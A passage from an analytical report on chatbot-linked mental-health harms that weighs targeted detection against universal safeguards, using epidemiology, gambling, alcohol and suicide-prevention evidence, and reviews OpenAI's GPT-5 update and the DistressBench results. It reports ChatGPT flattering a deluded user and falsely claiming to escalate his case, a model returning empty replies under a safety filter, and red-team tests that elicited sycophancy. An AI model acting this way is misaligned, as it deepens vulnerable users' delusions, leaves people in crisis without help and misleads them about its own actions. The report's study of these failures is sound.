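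Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, tested a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks with some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed for studying emotional wellbeing. The classifiers rated more than 85 percent of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent as affirming his uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

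Adler applied the classifiers afterwards, and Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any on such conversations at the time. The analysis also has no comparison group. GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, was known for agreeing with people, so the classifiers might have flagged its replies to many users who came to no harm. The results show that existing tools could have flagged Brooks's conversation, but not how many others they would have flagged.

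OpenAI also received a direct report from Brooks, which it did not need a classifier to detect. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, recounts that Brooks wrote to the company's support staff about "a severe psychological impact" and that they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. ChatGPT had told Brooks that it was escalating the conversation for review, which it could not do. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

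### People whom detectors miss

Screening for psychiatric diagnoses would have missed Brooks, and screening for minors would have missed both him and Rottenberg. Other people say nothing about their distress. If a detector catches 90 percent of those who express it but half of the people at risk never do, it catches only 45 percent of everyone at risk. Detection could make this worse, because users who learn that certain words set off an alert may avoid them. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher quoted by MPR News, points out that people can also switch to an account with no emergency contact.

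A person's risk can also change faster than their profile. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that people may have suicidal thoughts for years, but often move from thought to action within days or hours. A one-year forecast is little help in deciding when to act, and a shorter forecast has to predict a rarer event. Spittal and colleagues report that 6.5 percent of people discharged from a psychiatric facility harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1 percent do so within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, which is better than the pooled algorithms achieved, moving from a one-year to a four-week forecast lowers the positive predictive value from 58 to 30 percent. An assistant can detect a change within minutes while the person is talking to it, but not after they have stopped using it.

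Accuracy also varies between groups. One study in Spittal and colleagues' review tested suicide risk models at a health service for American Indian patients in the southwestern United States. The likelihood ratio was 1.3, so flagged patients had a 2.5 percent risk of self-harm, compared with 1.9 percent for all patients. This was one service, and the models may have failed for reasons particular to its records.

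OpenAI's announcement does not break down its detectors' performance by language or group. As with harm, an average can hide a serious gap. If nine-tenths of cases are in English, a detector that catches 95 percent of those but only 45 percent of cases in other languages still catches 90 percent overall. Companies also choose what to publish, and Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, warns that they are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them.

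### What profiling costs users

To predict susceptibility, a company would probably have to link months of a person's conversations and store a guess about their mental health. The guess could be wrong, and a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it. Users who know the company does this might stop confiding in the assistant, which would then help them less, and the company's guesses would become less accurate.

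Much of this burden falls on people who were never at risk. With the 99 percent specific detector, staff who reviewed every flag would read the conversations of about 16 unaffected people for each person with signs of psychosis or mania. Errors in age prediction can also lead to adults giving up more personal information. According to TechRadar, adults whom ChatGPT misclassifies as teenagers can correct the error through an outside verification company, which may ask for an official ID or a selfie video.

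Scoring the assistant's replies, as Adler did, is less intrusive than scoring users. Software still has to process the conversation, but the company doesn't need to infer or store a diagnosis of the user. It can also fix problems it finds in the replies by changing the model.

### How many false flags a response can tolerate

Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a response brings an average benefit b to a person who is at risk and an average cost c to one who isn't, it does more good than harm when

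positive predictive value × b > (1 − positive predictive value) × c

At 6 percent, the benefit to an affected person has to be about 16 times the burden on an unaffected one. A gentler reply or a question about how the user is feeling could easily meet that standard, since it takes an unaffected person a few seconds. A call to the police probably could not, because it might frighten or endanger someone who was only writing fiction, and could also harm a person who really is in crisis. At 39 percent, the benefit needs to be only 1.6 times the burden. For an algorithm that predicted suicide among ordinary users with the pooled accuracy, it would have to be about 1,100 times the burden.

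Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation that found similar differences between treatments. At 95 percent specificity, follow-up contact could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of 17 percent, whereas cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, needed 36 percent. The pooled algorithms meet both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues still object to using them to ration care, because more than half the people who later harm themselves would score below the cutoff and get no care.

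A gentle first response can also make a stronger one safer by narrowing the group that receives it. Suppose the assistant asks each of the roughly 10,600 flagged users a direct question, and their answers identify people at risk with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. About 570 people at risk and 500 others would remain flagged. The positive predictive value would rise from 6 to 53 percent, but overall sensitivity would fall from 90 to 81 percent. A second classifier reading the same messages would probably add less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

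## When does protecting everyone prevent more harm than protecting those at highest risk?

A universal safeguard prevents more harm than a targeted one when enough of the harm falls on people outside the high-risk group, or when the targeted safeguard helps too few people inside it. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the case for universal prevention in the 1980s, mostly with examples from heart disease. Evidence from gambling, alcohol, suicide prevention and schools supports his argument in some cases but not others.

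### Rose's argument

Rose separated two questions that doctors tend to confuse: why one person falls ill and another does not, and why a disease is common in one population and rare in another. High blood pressure was common among London civil servants but absent among Kenyan nomads. Genes might explain most of the differences within each group, but not why the London group as a whole had higher blood pressure. Comparing individuals cannot reveal a cause to which they are all equally exposed. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would distinguish the patients from everyone else.

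Research on AI assistants can miss a shared cause in the same way. If all users talk to the same overly agreeable model, comparing harmed and unharmed users may identify loneliness or a history of mania as risk factors, but not the model's agreeableness. To detect its effect, researchers would have to compare users of different models, or of the same model before and after an update.

Rose called targeted prevention the high-risk strategy and saw real strengths in it. The advice suits the person who gets it, and both patient and doctor have a reason to act on it. Limited resources go where they do the most good, and any side effects fall on the people with the most to gain. In one trial, Rose's team screened about 20,000 male civil servants and found about 1,500 smokers with signs of especially high risk. The team counseled a random half of these smokers, and this worked very well. Rose thought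 it did so because the men knew they had a special reason to quit. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes the appeal of targeting as an "individualising pull" on prevention.

The main weakness of targeting people at highest risk is that it is hard to predict who will be harmed. In a British heart disease project, 2 percent of men had both the usual risk factors and early signs of disease. Their chance of a heart attack within five years was 22 percent, compared with 4 percent for all the men. Even so, most of them had no heart attack, and they accounted for only 12 percent of the heart attacks. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues likewise found that over 29 years, most dementia arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk did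 not develop it.

Rose also considered the high-risk strategy temporary. It leaves the underlying cause in place, so new susceptible people keep appearing, as in Vaupel and Yashin's model of people who become frail. And it requires people to eat, drink or behave differently from their friends, which is hard to keep up.

His best-known example concerns Down syndrome, which is much more likely when the mother is older:

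| Mother's age | Cases per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
| 30–39 | 1.9 | 21% | 36% |
| 40 and over | 14.2 | 1% | 13% |

A mother aged 40 or over has about 20 times the risk of a mother under 30, but older mothers are so few that screening only them would miss 87 percent of cases.

The alternative is to lower the risk of the whole population. Rose calculated that reducing everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimeters of mercury would prevent about 30 percent of the deaths due to blood pressure. Such a measure can greatly benefit a population but hardly benefit any one member, since most people would have been fine anyway. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Later papers, including *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, often use the name for the underlying pattern that most cases come from people at low or moderate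 risk.

When a measure applied to everyone helps each person only a little, a rare side effect can cancel the benefit. Rose cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. He therefore argued that removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke, is probably safe, but that adding something new, such as a drug, requires evidence of safety first. By that standard, making an assistant less flattering requires less evidence of safety than giving every user a psychological exercise.

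### A break-even rule

Rose's argument doesn't say how much of the harm must fall outside the high-risk group before universal protection wins. A simple calculation does. Call the total harm without any safeguard H, and the high-risk group's share of it p. A universal safeguard cuts everyone's risk by a fraction u. A targeted one reaches a share s of the high-risk group and cuts the risk of those it reaches by a fraction t. Then

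harm prevented by the universal safeguard = u × H

harm prevented by the targeted safeguard = s × t × p × H

The universal safeguard prevents more harm when

p < u / (s × t)

Suppose that an assistant has a million users, that 1 percent of them are at high risk, and that the rest have a 0.1 percent chance of harm in a year. The universal safeguard cuts risk by 15 percent. The targeted one reaches 60 percent of high-risk users and halves their risk. The threshold is 0.15 / (0.6 × 0.5), or 50 percent:

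| Yearly risk in the high-risk group | Harms with no safeguard | High-risk group's share | Universal safeguard prevents | Targeted safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,490 | 34% | 224 | 150 |
| 9.9% | 1,980 | 50% | 297 | 297 |
| 20% | 2,990 | 67% | 449 | 600 |

If high-risk users have a 5 percent risk, they are 50 times as likely to be harmed as everyone else, yet the weaker universal safeguard still prevents more harm than the targeted one. The two prevent equal harm only when the high-risk group has 99 times the risk of other users. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways of reducing smoking, makes the same general point, that targeting can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in the high-risk group.

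The size of the targeted group also matters. In the gamma distribution of frailty with g = 4, used in earlier examples, the frailest 1 percent of people carry only about 13 percent of the total risk, and the frailest 10 percent carry about 59 percent. If the harm is rare and a company could rank its users correctly, targeting the frailest 10 percent would prevent slightly more harm than the universal safeguard in the example, while targeting the frailest 1 percent would prevent about a quarter as much.

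The value of s can't exceed the detector's sensitivity. Algorithms that predict suicide have a pooled sensitivity of 45 percent, and setting s to that value raises the threshold from 50 to 67 percent. If the help that follows also cuts risk by 30 percent instead of 50, s × t is 13.5 percent. This is less than u, so the universal safeguard prevents more harm even if high-risk users suffer all the harm.

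A universal safeguard may not cut everyone's risk by the same fraction. If it cuts the risk of high-risk users by h and everyone else's by u, it prevents more harm than the targeted safeguard when

p < u / (s × t + u − h)

This formula works as long as h is less than s × t + u. If the universal safeguard does nothing for high-risk users, the threshold in the example falls from 50 to 33 percent. If it cuts their risk by 30 percent, twice the reduction for everyone else, it prevents as much harm in the high-risk group as the targeted safeguard does and also protects everyone else, so targeting can never prevent more harm.

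Neither formula includes the burden on people who didn't need protection. If the targeted safeguard relies on a detector with 99 percent specificity, it will flag 9,900 low-risk users along with 6,000 high-risk ones. It therefore burdens about 15,900 people, while the universal safeguard burdens a million. With a 5 percent risk in the high-risk group, the universal safeguard prevents about 70 more harms than the targeted one, even counting the five or so that the targeted one prevents among falsely flagged users. If both place the same burden on each person they reach, the universal safeguard is worth choosing only if preventing one more harm justifies burdening about 14,000 more people.

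If the burden is one minute a year, 14,000 of them add up to about ten days, and most people would give up ten days to avoid a psychotic episode. If it is an hour a year, they add up to about 600 days, and whether that is worth it depends on how bad the harm is. A universal safeguard may also cause harm. One that prevents 224 harms among a million users helps about one user in 4,500. If it caused an equally bad harm just as often, it would do no good overall. By the rule of three, ruling that out would take a trial with more than 13,000 participants and no cases of the harm.

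### Gambling and the weight of mild harm

Researchers who study gambling have argued at length about the value of p. Their surveys usually classify gamblers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which asks nine questions about a person's gambling and its consequences. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 means moderate risk, and 8 or more means problem gambling. In *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, Browne and Rockloff (2018) asked 1,524 gamblers about 72 possible consequences and weighted the answers to match the Australian state of Victoria. For most of the 72, lower-risk gamblers as a group accounted for more cases than problem gamblers did. This was true of losing a job, the end of a relationship and needing emergency welfare, but not of some rare and severe harms.

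Other estimates also attribute most gambling harm to people below the highest risk level. The Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation's *Hidden harm* attributes 85 percent of gambling harm in Victoria to low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers. According to UMass Amherst's *Most Gambling Harms in Massachusetts Reported by Low-risk Gamblers*, low-risk gamblers accounted for nearly three-quarters of the harms in that state before its casinos opened. The Massachusetts figure doesn't weight harms by severity, so a small regret counts as much as a divorce.

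Critics object to how studies count harm. Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, argue that yes-or-no questions understate harm among problem gamblers, because someone who argues with a spouse about gambling every week gives the same answer as someone who did so once. They also think some studies set the threshold for harm too low. In *Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (2022), Delfabbro, King and Georgiou add that many of the harms low-risk gamblers report most often are just time or money diverted from other uses. Spending $20 on a bet leaves $20 less for other things, as would spending it on a cinema ticket.

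In *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, Browne and Rockloff (2017) reply that their estimate of the total burden did not depend on counting harms. Experts, gamblers and others judged how much a typical set of consequences would reduce a person's quality of life, and could answer "not at all". Browne and Rockloff then multiplied these judgments by the number of people in each risk group. They concede that stigma toward gambling may have inflated the ratings of mild harm, and that nobody had yet subtracted the enjoyment people get from gambling.

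How much weight mild harm gets can decide the matter. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, report weights for Victoria of 0.44 for problem gambling, 0.29 for moderate risk and 0.13 for low risk, on a scale where 1 is the difference between ideal health and a life not worth living. Researchers later compared how 2,603 Australian gamblers described their own health, adjusting for drinking, mental illness and other differences. This gave much smaller losses of 0.099, 0.051 and 0.005. The table applies both sets of weights to the shares of British adults in each group in 2025, as reported in SBC News' *GSGB for 2025 revealed* (2026):

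| PGSI group | Share of British adults | Share of harm, judged weights | Share of harm, weights from reported health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7.8% | 33% | 9% |
| Moderate risk | 3.5% | 33% | 39% |
| Problem gambling | 2.4% | 34% | 52% |

This is a rough calculation that applies Australian weights to a British survey. But at the break-even example's 50 percent threshold, the first set of weights would clearly favor a universal safeguard and the second would slightly favor a targeted one. The loss for low-risk gamblers is also uncertain, and could plausibly be zero or three times the estimate.

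*Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, a systematic review, finds that most harm occurs among lower-risk gamblers, but the most severe harm, such as serious psychological distress, occurs mainly among problem gamblers. Browne and colleagues cite a New South Wales survey of only moderate to severe harms, which found that problem gamblers experienced about half of them. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent suicides may therefore favor targeting more than one who wants to raise total wellbeing, even if they agree on the data.

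Much the same dispute applies to AI assistants. OpenAI's counts leave out mild losses, and if those losses are real and common, most of the harm may fall on users whom no detector would flag. But spending an evening with a chatbot instead of the television may be no loss at all, and Delfabbro and King's objection would apply to researchers who counted it as harm.

Risk scores can also miss susceptible people. The Gambling Commission's *Exploring demographic differences in adverse consequences from gambling* analyzes the British survey and finds that people who were younger, poorer or from ethnic minorities reported more bad consequences than others with the same PGSI score. Someone with little money, for instance, is less able to absorb a loss. Few people who scored zero reported any consequences, but that group includes most of Britain's gamblers, so it may still account for a meaningful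 share of the harm. An AI company that looked only at how people use its assistant could also miss susceptible users.

There is less evidence on universal limits for gambling than for alcohol. *Gambling consumption and harm* describes Norway's 2006 ban on banknote slots in gambling machines, which made gambling slightly less convenient for everyone and didn't require identifying who was at risk. After the ban, young people gambled less often on average, and the drop appeared among light, moderate and frequent gamblers.

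### Alcohol and a universal measure that affects heavy drinkers most

On May 1, 2018, Scotland made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than £0.50 per unit (8 grams of pure alcohol). The rule covers every drinker but raises the price only of cheap drinks. In *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023) compared monthly death rates from January 2012 until the rule began with those in the 32 months after, using England, which had no such rule, as a control.

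Alcohol sales fell by about 3 percent, but deaths from causes due entirely to alcohol were 13.4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (confidence interval 8.3 to 18.4 percent), or about 156 fewer deaths a year. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1 percent, though that could have been chance. Alcohol deaths rose in both countries from late 2019, so the estimate depends on England being a good guide to what would have happened in Scotland. The pandemic makes that harder to judge, although the analysis adjusted for differences in lockdown rules.

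Deaths could fall so much more than sales because the cheapest alcohol goes mainly to heavy drinkers. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, estimate purchases in Scotland with the £0.50 minimum in place:

| Type of drinker | Share of drinkers | Units a week | Units a week bought at £0.50–0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 71% | 4.8 | 1.3 |
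| Hazardous | 25% | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| Harmful | 4% | 63.9 | 37.2 |

A harmful drinker buys nearly 30 times as much of the cheapest alcohol as a moderate drinker, so a small rise in the minimum price costs the harmful drinker nearly 30 times as much unless they cut down. In the break-even rule, this means h is much larger than u. Heavy drinkers presumably account for nearly all deaths from causes such as alcoholic liver disease, which would normally favor targeting them. But to match the price rule's effect, a targeted program would have had to reach, say, 30 percent of heavy drinkers and cut the risk of death among those it reached by 45 percent.

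The heaviest drinkers may be an exception. For *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people accessing treatment*, Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024) interviewed 706 people in Scotland and northern England, most of whom were in alcohol services. In Scotland, the share who paid less than £0.50 a unit on average fell from 61 to 6 percent within nine months. Their drinking did not clearly change, going from 188 units a week before minimum pricing to 168 soon after and 192 later. Drinking in England changed in much the same way.

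The study recruited different people each time and could reliably detect only a drop of about a fifth or more, so it may have missed a smaller one. It also covered only people who had sought treatment. Holmes and colleagues think dependent drinkers probably did cut down, because deaths from alcohol dependence and liver disease fell quickly, which could happen only if people who were already ill drank less. The study and Holmes and colleagues could both be right if some dependent drinkers cut down and those who ended up in treatment did not. Either way, the price rule doesn't replace treatment.

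The measure also had drawbacks. Kopasker, Whybrow and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of minimum unit pricing for alcohol on food purchases*, found that household spending on food fell by 1.0 percent in Scotland compared with northern England, and that households spent less on fruit and vegetables. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in food spending could be close to zero. A universal measure can also weaken if nobody updates it. Because of inflation, the minimum had to be £0.63 by the end of 2024 to keep its real value, and Scotland raised it to £0.65 that September. Holmes and colleagues project that this will reduce the number of harmful drinkers by 29 percent compared with keeping the old minimum in real terms.

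As with drinking, a minority of people account for much of AI use, and some evidence suggests that susceptible people are among the heavier users. A universal change that matters more as a conversation gets longer, such as training a model not to become more agreeable over hundreds of messages, could work like a minimum price for alcohol. It would hardly affect someone who asks for a recipe but would greatly affect someone who talks all night.

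Alcohol pricing is an imperfect comparison for AI assistants. Scots who drink above the moderate level buy about four-fifths of the cheapest alcohol, so a price rule targets them fairly well. Long hours with an assistant are a poorer guide to harm, since many of the heaviest users are writing software. A limit on hours would restrict these users too, but changing how the model responds to delusions would not.

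### Suicide prevention, where prediction is poor

*The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies Rose's argument to suicide and recommends balancing measures for whole populations with measures for susceptible individuals. Because suicide is so hard to predict, some of the strongest evidence is for population-wide measures. The most effective of these have made a common and lethal method harder to use.

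Britain unintentionally removed a common suicide method for everyone. In 1963, poisoning with domestic gas accounted for more than 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales. Over the next decade, gas suppliers switched to products without carbon monoxide, mainly for economic reasons. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew's 1988 review reports that suicides fell 35 percent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while rates were rising in most of Europe. Few people seem to have switched to other methods. Sri Lanka's suicide rate fell by about 70 percent between 1995 and 2015, after the country banned its most toxic pesticides in stages. Neither country ran a randomized trial, and other changes may have contributed, but the falls were large and came mainly from the restricted methods.

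In a population of one million with 100 suicides a year, screening with the pooled algorithms would flag about 45 of the people who die, along with some 50,000 others. If follow-up care halved the risk of everyone flagged, a generous assumption, it would prevent about 22 deaths. A universal measure would prevent as many if it cut suicides by 22 percent, which is less than the fall in England and Wales.

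In a trial published in 2015, Danuta Wasserman and colleagues directly compared these approaches among 11,110 pupils at 168 schools in ten European countries. They randomly assigned schools to a classroom program on mental health for all pupils, training for staff in recognizing pupils at risk, screening by professionals with referral to care, or a control condition with posters. After a year, 0.70 percent of pupils in the classroom program had newly attempted suicide, compared with 1.51 percent in the control schools. Neither screening nor staff training clearly changed the rate. There were only 14 attempts in the classroom program and 34 in the control schools, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

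For AI assistants, the nearest equivalent to removing toxic gas from homes is refusing to give anyone instructions for suicide. This protects people whom a detector would miss, because it doesn't depend on guessing the user's state of mind. But users can open another chatbot or a search engine more easily than people could find a substitute for the gas. The delay may still help, because many people move from thought to action within hours and the impulse can pass.

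Changing a product for everyone can prevent only the deaths to which the product contributes. Gas was involved in more than two-fifths of suicides, so removing it could save many lives. If an assistant contributed to 2 percent of its users' suicides, changing its replies could prevent at most that 2 percent, unless the changes also made it better at helping people whose troubles began elsewhere. Connecting a suicidal user with a person who can help might prevent a death whatever the cause, which is a reason to offer targeted help even when detection is poor.

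### School programs that may not suit everyone

The case for treating everyone alike is weakest for school mental health programs. In a 2021 review, Aliza Werner-Seidler and colleagues pooled 118 trials of school programs to prevent depression and anxiety. The average benefits were small, and programs for pupils with symptoms or risk factors reduced depression more than programs for whole classes did.

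A larger effect per pupil doesn't by itself mean that targeting prevents more depression. If a targeted program does twice as much for each pupil but reaches only a fifth of them, it produces 40 percent as much total improvement as a program for everyone. Universal programs also have smaller average effects partly because they include pupils with no symptoms, who have little room to improve. However, Deborah Caldwell and colleagues combined 137 school and university studies in 2019 and found little evidence that either type of program works, and reaching more pupils doesn't help if a program has no effect.

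A universal program can even do harm. In MYRIAD, a large British trial, Willem Kuyken and colleagues compared mindfulness lessons with ordinary social and emotional teaching for about 8,400 pupils aged 11 to 13 at 84 schools. A year later, the mindfulness group did no better on risk of depression, wellbeing or behavior. A further analysis by Jesus Montero-Marin and colleagues suggested that pupils already at higher risk of mental health problems had done slightly worse with mindfulness than with the ordinary teaching, though subgroup results like these can arise by chance. One possible explanation is that the lessons drew some pupils' attention to upsetting thoughts without giving them anyone to help.

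In the break-even rule, this corresponds to a negative h. Suppose the universal safeguard in the example still lowers most users' risk by 15 percent but raises the high-risk group's risk by 5 percent. If that group's yearly risk is 5 percent, the safeguard prevents 124 harms overall instead of 224, fewer than the 150 that targeting prevents. Total harm still falls by 8 percent, so the safeguard looks beneficial on average even though it increases the risk for users who were already in most danger.

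AI companies would face the same problem if they gave every user the same psychological content, such as a breathing exercise, a question about mood or a warning about dependence. A reminder that a chatbot isn't human may help most people but distress someone who has no one else to talk to. A fixed message, like a set course taught in a classroom, can't be adjusted for each person. An assistant can adjust its ordinary replies, which gives it an advantage over a classroom lesson if it adjusts them well.

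### Protecting everyone, and some people more

Most health systems use both strategies. Rose thought they rarely competed, although he gave priority to removing the causes of disease. In his 2010 review of health inequality in England, Michael Marmot proposed combining them through "proportionate universalism", in which everyone gets some help, and its scale and intensity increase with need. He proposed this because health worsens step by step from the richest to the poorest. A program for only the poorest tenth would miss most people whose health suffers from disadvantage. Giving everyone identical help might leave the health gap between rich and poor as wide as before.

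In the break-even example, using both safeguards prevents more harm than either alone, provided that the targeted one still halves the risk that remains:

| Yearly risk in the high-risk group | Universal only | Targeted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 224 | 150 | 351 |
| 20% | 449 | 600 | 959 |

The totals for both safeguards together are slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because the universal safeguard already prevents some of the harm that the targeted one would have prevented. A company that can afford only one still needs the break-even rule to choose between them. But many safeguards for assistants are cheap to run once built, and a company that can afford both only has to decide whether adding the targeted one is worth the burden on the people it flags.

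Using both safeguards together also makes detection errors less harmful. In the example, the targeted safeguard misses 4,000 high-risk users. At a 5 percent risk, 200 of them would come to harm without other protection, and the universal safeguard prevents 30 of those cases. A user flagged by mistake receives somewhat more protection than necessary, which matters little if the extra step is gentle.

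Extra help doesn't always go to those who need it most. Rose observed that people at low risk are often the most willing to attend screening, and users with stable lives may be the most likely to turn on an optional safety setting. Scotland's alcohol price rule avoided this problem because it applied to everyone, and its effect grew with the amount of cheap alcohol a person bought. Deaths due entirely to alcohol fell by 18 to 34 percent in the most deprived 40 percent of areas, with no clear change elsewhere.

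An assistant could provide graded protection in a similar way, by responding to the conversation instead of to a profile of the user. Every user would get a model that doesn't endorse delusions. Someone who talked about a secret mission for hours would also get more frequent reality checks, and someone who mentioned a plan to die would be offered contact with a person. But a highly susceptible user who says little and uses the assistant lightly would get only the minimum protection, so that minimum has to be good enough to protect a susceptible person in a short, ordinary conversation.

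## Which safeguards do AI companies and laws use, and do they work?

AI companies and lawmakers use both universal and targeted safeguards. Companies train models not to flatter users or endorse delusions, and several laws require notices that the user is talking to an AI. Targeted safeguards include switching some users to a different model, giving teenagers a restricted version, and alerting a user's parent or friend. Assistants now respond better to people in distress than they did in 2024, but the main tests score the assistants' replies and don't measure whether users are harmed less.

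### Training the model's default behavior

Training changes the replies everyone gets, including people a detector would miss. OpenAI describes an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. With help from more than 170 clinicians, the company wrote guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant. It then trained the model to follow them. In OpenAI's example, a user believes passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

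OpenAI estimates that the update reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65 to 80 percent. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller reduction in undesired ones, of 39 to 52 percent. The table adds a third measure, calculated from the scores that OpenAI's automated tests gave the old and new models:

| Topic | Real conversations, OpenAI's estimate | Hard test cases, automated scoring | Hard test cases, clinicians |
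|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 89% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 61% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 80% fewer | 94% fewer | 42% fewer |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two measures use an earlier GPT-5 as the baseline. Still, the clinicians didn't find the largest improvement, even though GPT-4o was known for agreeing with users. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it automatically, whereas the clinicians could object to faults that the guides left out.

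Disagreement among the clinicians could also explain much of the gap. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, about the rate expected if each misjudged 15 percent of replies at random. If undesired replies really fell from 40 to 10 percent, a reduction of three-quarters, clinicians with that error rate would record a fall from 43 to 22 percent, or only about half. The smaller figures therefore don't prove that OpenAI's estimate is too high.

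A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many bad replies remain. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 20 percent of replies to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the rate for real conversations. On the hard test cases, 3 to 9 percent of the new model's replies still failed the automated scoring.

### Recognizing a crisis and offering help

ChatGPT's training also teaches it to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to direct people to a local crisis line. In October 2026, Nix reported in TIME (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*) that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to such resources. The research was *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), conducted at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

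Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they approved a checklist of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. Three AI models scored the final replies of 25 leading models against the checklists. The best model met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Nearly all the models avoided harmful content and moralizing. They did worse at calming the situation, where the median model met 46 percent of the criteria, and at pointing to specific help, where it met 70 percent.

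Models recognized the crisis fully but missed at least one recommended way of connecting the user with help in 35.3 percent of the conversations they had recognized. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes these as cases in which the model did not direct the user to a hotline, which is wrong. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them, 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. For every 1,000 conversations in which a model recognized the crisis, that works out as follows:

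| What the model did | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Took every recommended action | 647 |
| Missed an action but named a crisis line or emergency service | about 272 |
| Missed an action and offered only some other route to human help | about 62 |
| Offered no route to human help at any point | about 19 |

The most common fault was therefore incomplete or generic advice. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in this sample, the model had earlier suggested a way to get help but left it out of its last reply. The scoring counts this as a failure, although the user could still scroll up and find the suggestion.

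The checklists may also require too much. When the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion they had missed, the models usually preferred their own. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the clinicians or the models had the better judgment. Longer replies scored higher, though someone in crisis might not read a long reply. The top model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moves the top model from first place to seventh.

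Other results are harder to excuse. The models did hardly any better when a user was already acting on a plan (71.9 percent) than when the user was still planning (70.0 percent). One model returned nothing in 34 percent of conversations with escalating agitation, apparently because of a safety filter, but in only 0.8 percent of conversations about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored all these empty responses as safe.

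Most of the longer conversations in DistressBench had only three user messages. The researchers also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. These results show that a determined user could get past the model's safeguards, but they do not measure how often ordinary users do. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar weakness in six major models tested by the company Mpathic. Across 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

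Even a good referral helps only if the user follows it. Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line, cited by Voss, says it is unclear who follows through on referrals and whether the handoff to human support works.

### Measuring the effect on users

Some of the trials already described are indirect evidence about safeguards, because they randomized the behavior a safeguard would change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a neutral chatbot were slightly more satisfied with their real-world interactions than people who used a flattering one, and Kirk and colleagues found fewer signs of dependency when the chatbot was less warm. If real products work the same way, training against flattery and companion-like behavior should do some good on average. Neither trial tested a company's own safeguard, and both were too small to show an effect on rare crises.

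According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots concluded that the effects of sycophancy and other model faults on users remain unclear. Until those effects are measured, nobody can calculate how much harm fixing the faults would prevent.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run much larger trials than academics can. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.15 to 0.12 percent in the weekly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI already introduces features gradually, so it could choose at random who gets a new safeguard first and compare them with people still waiting, without permanently denying it to anyone.

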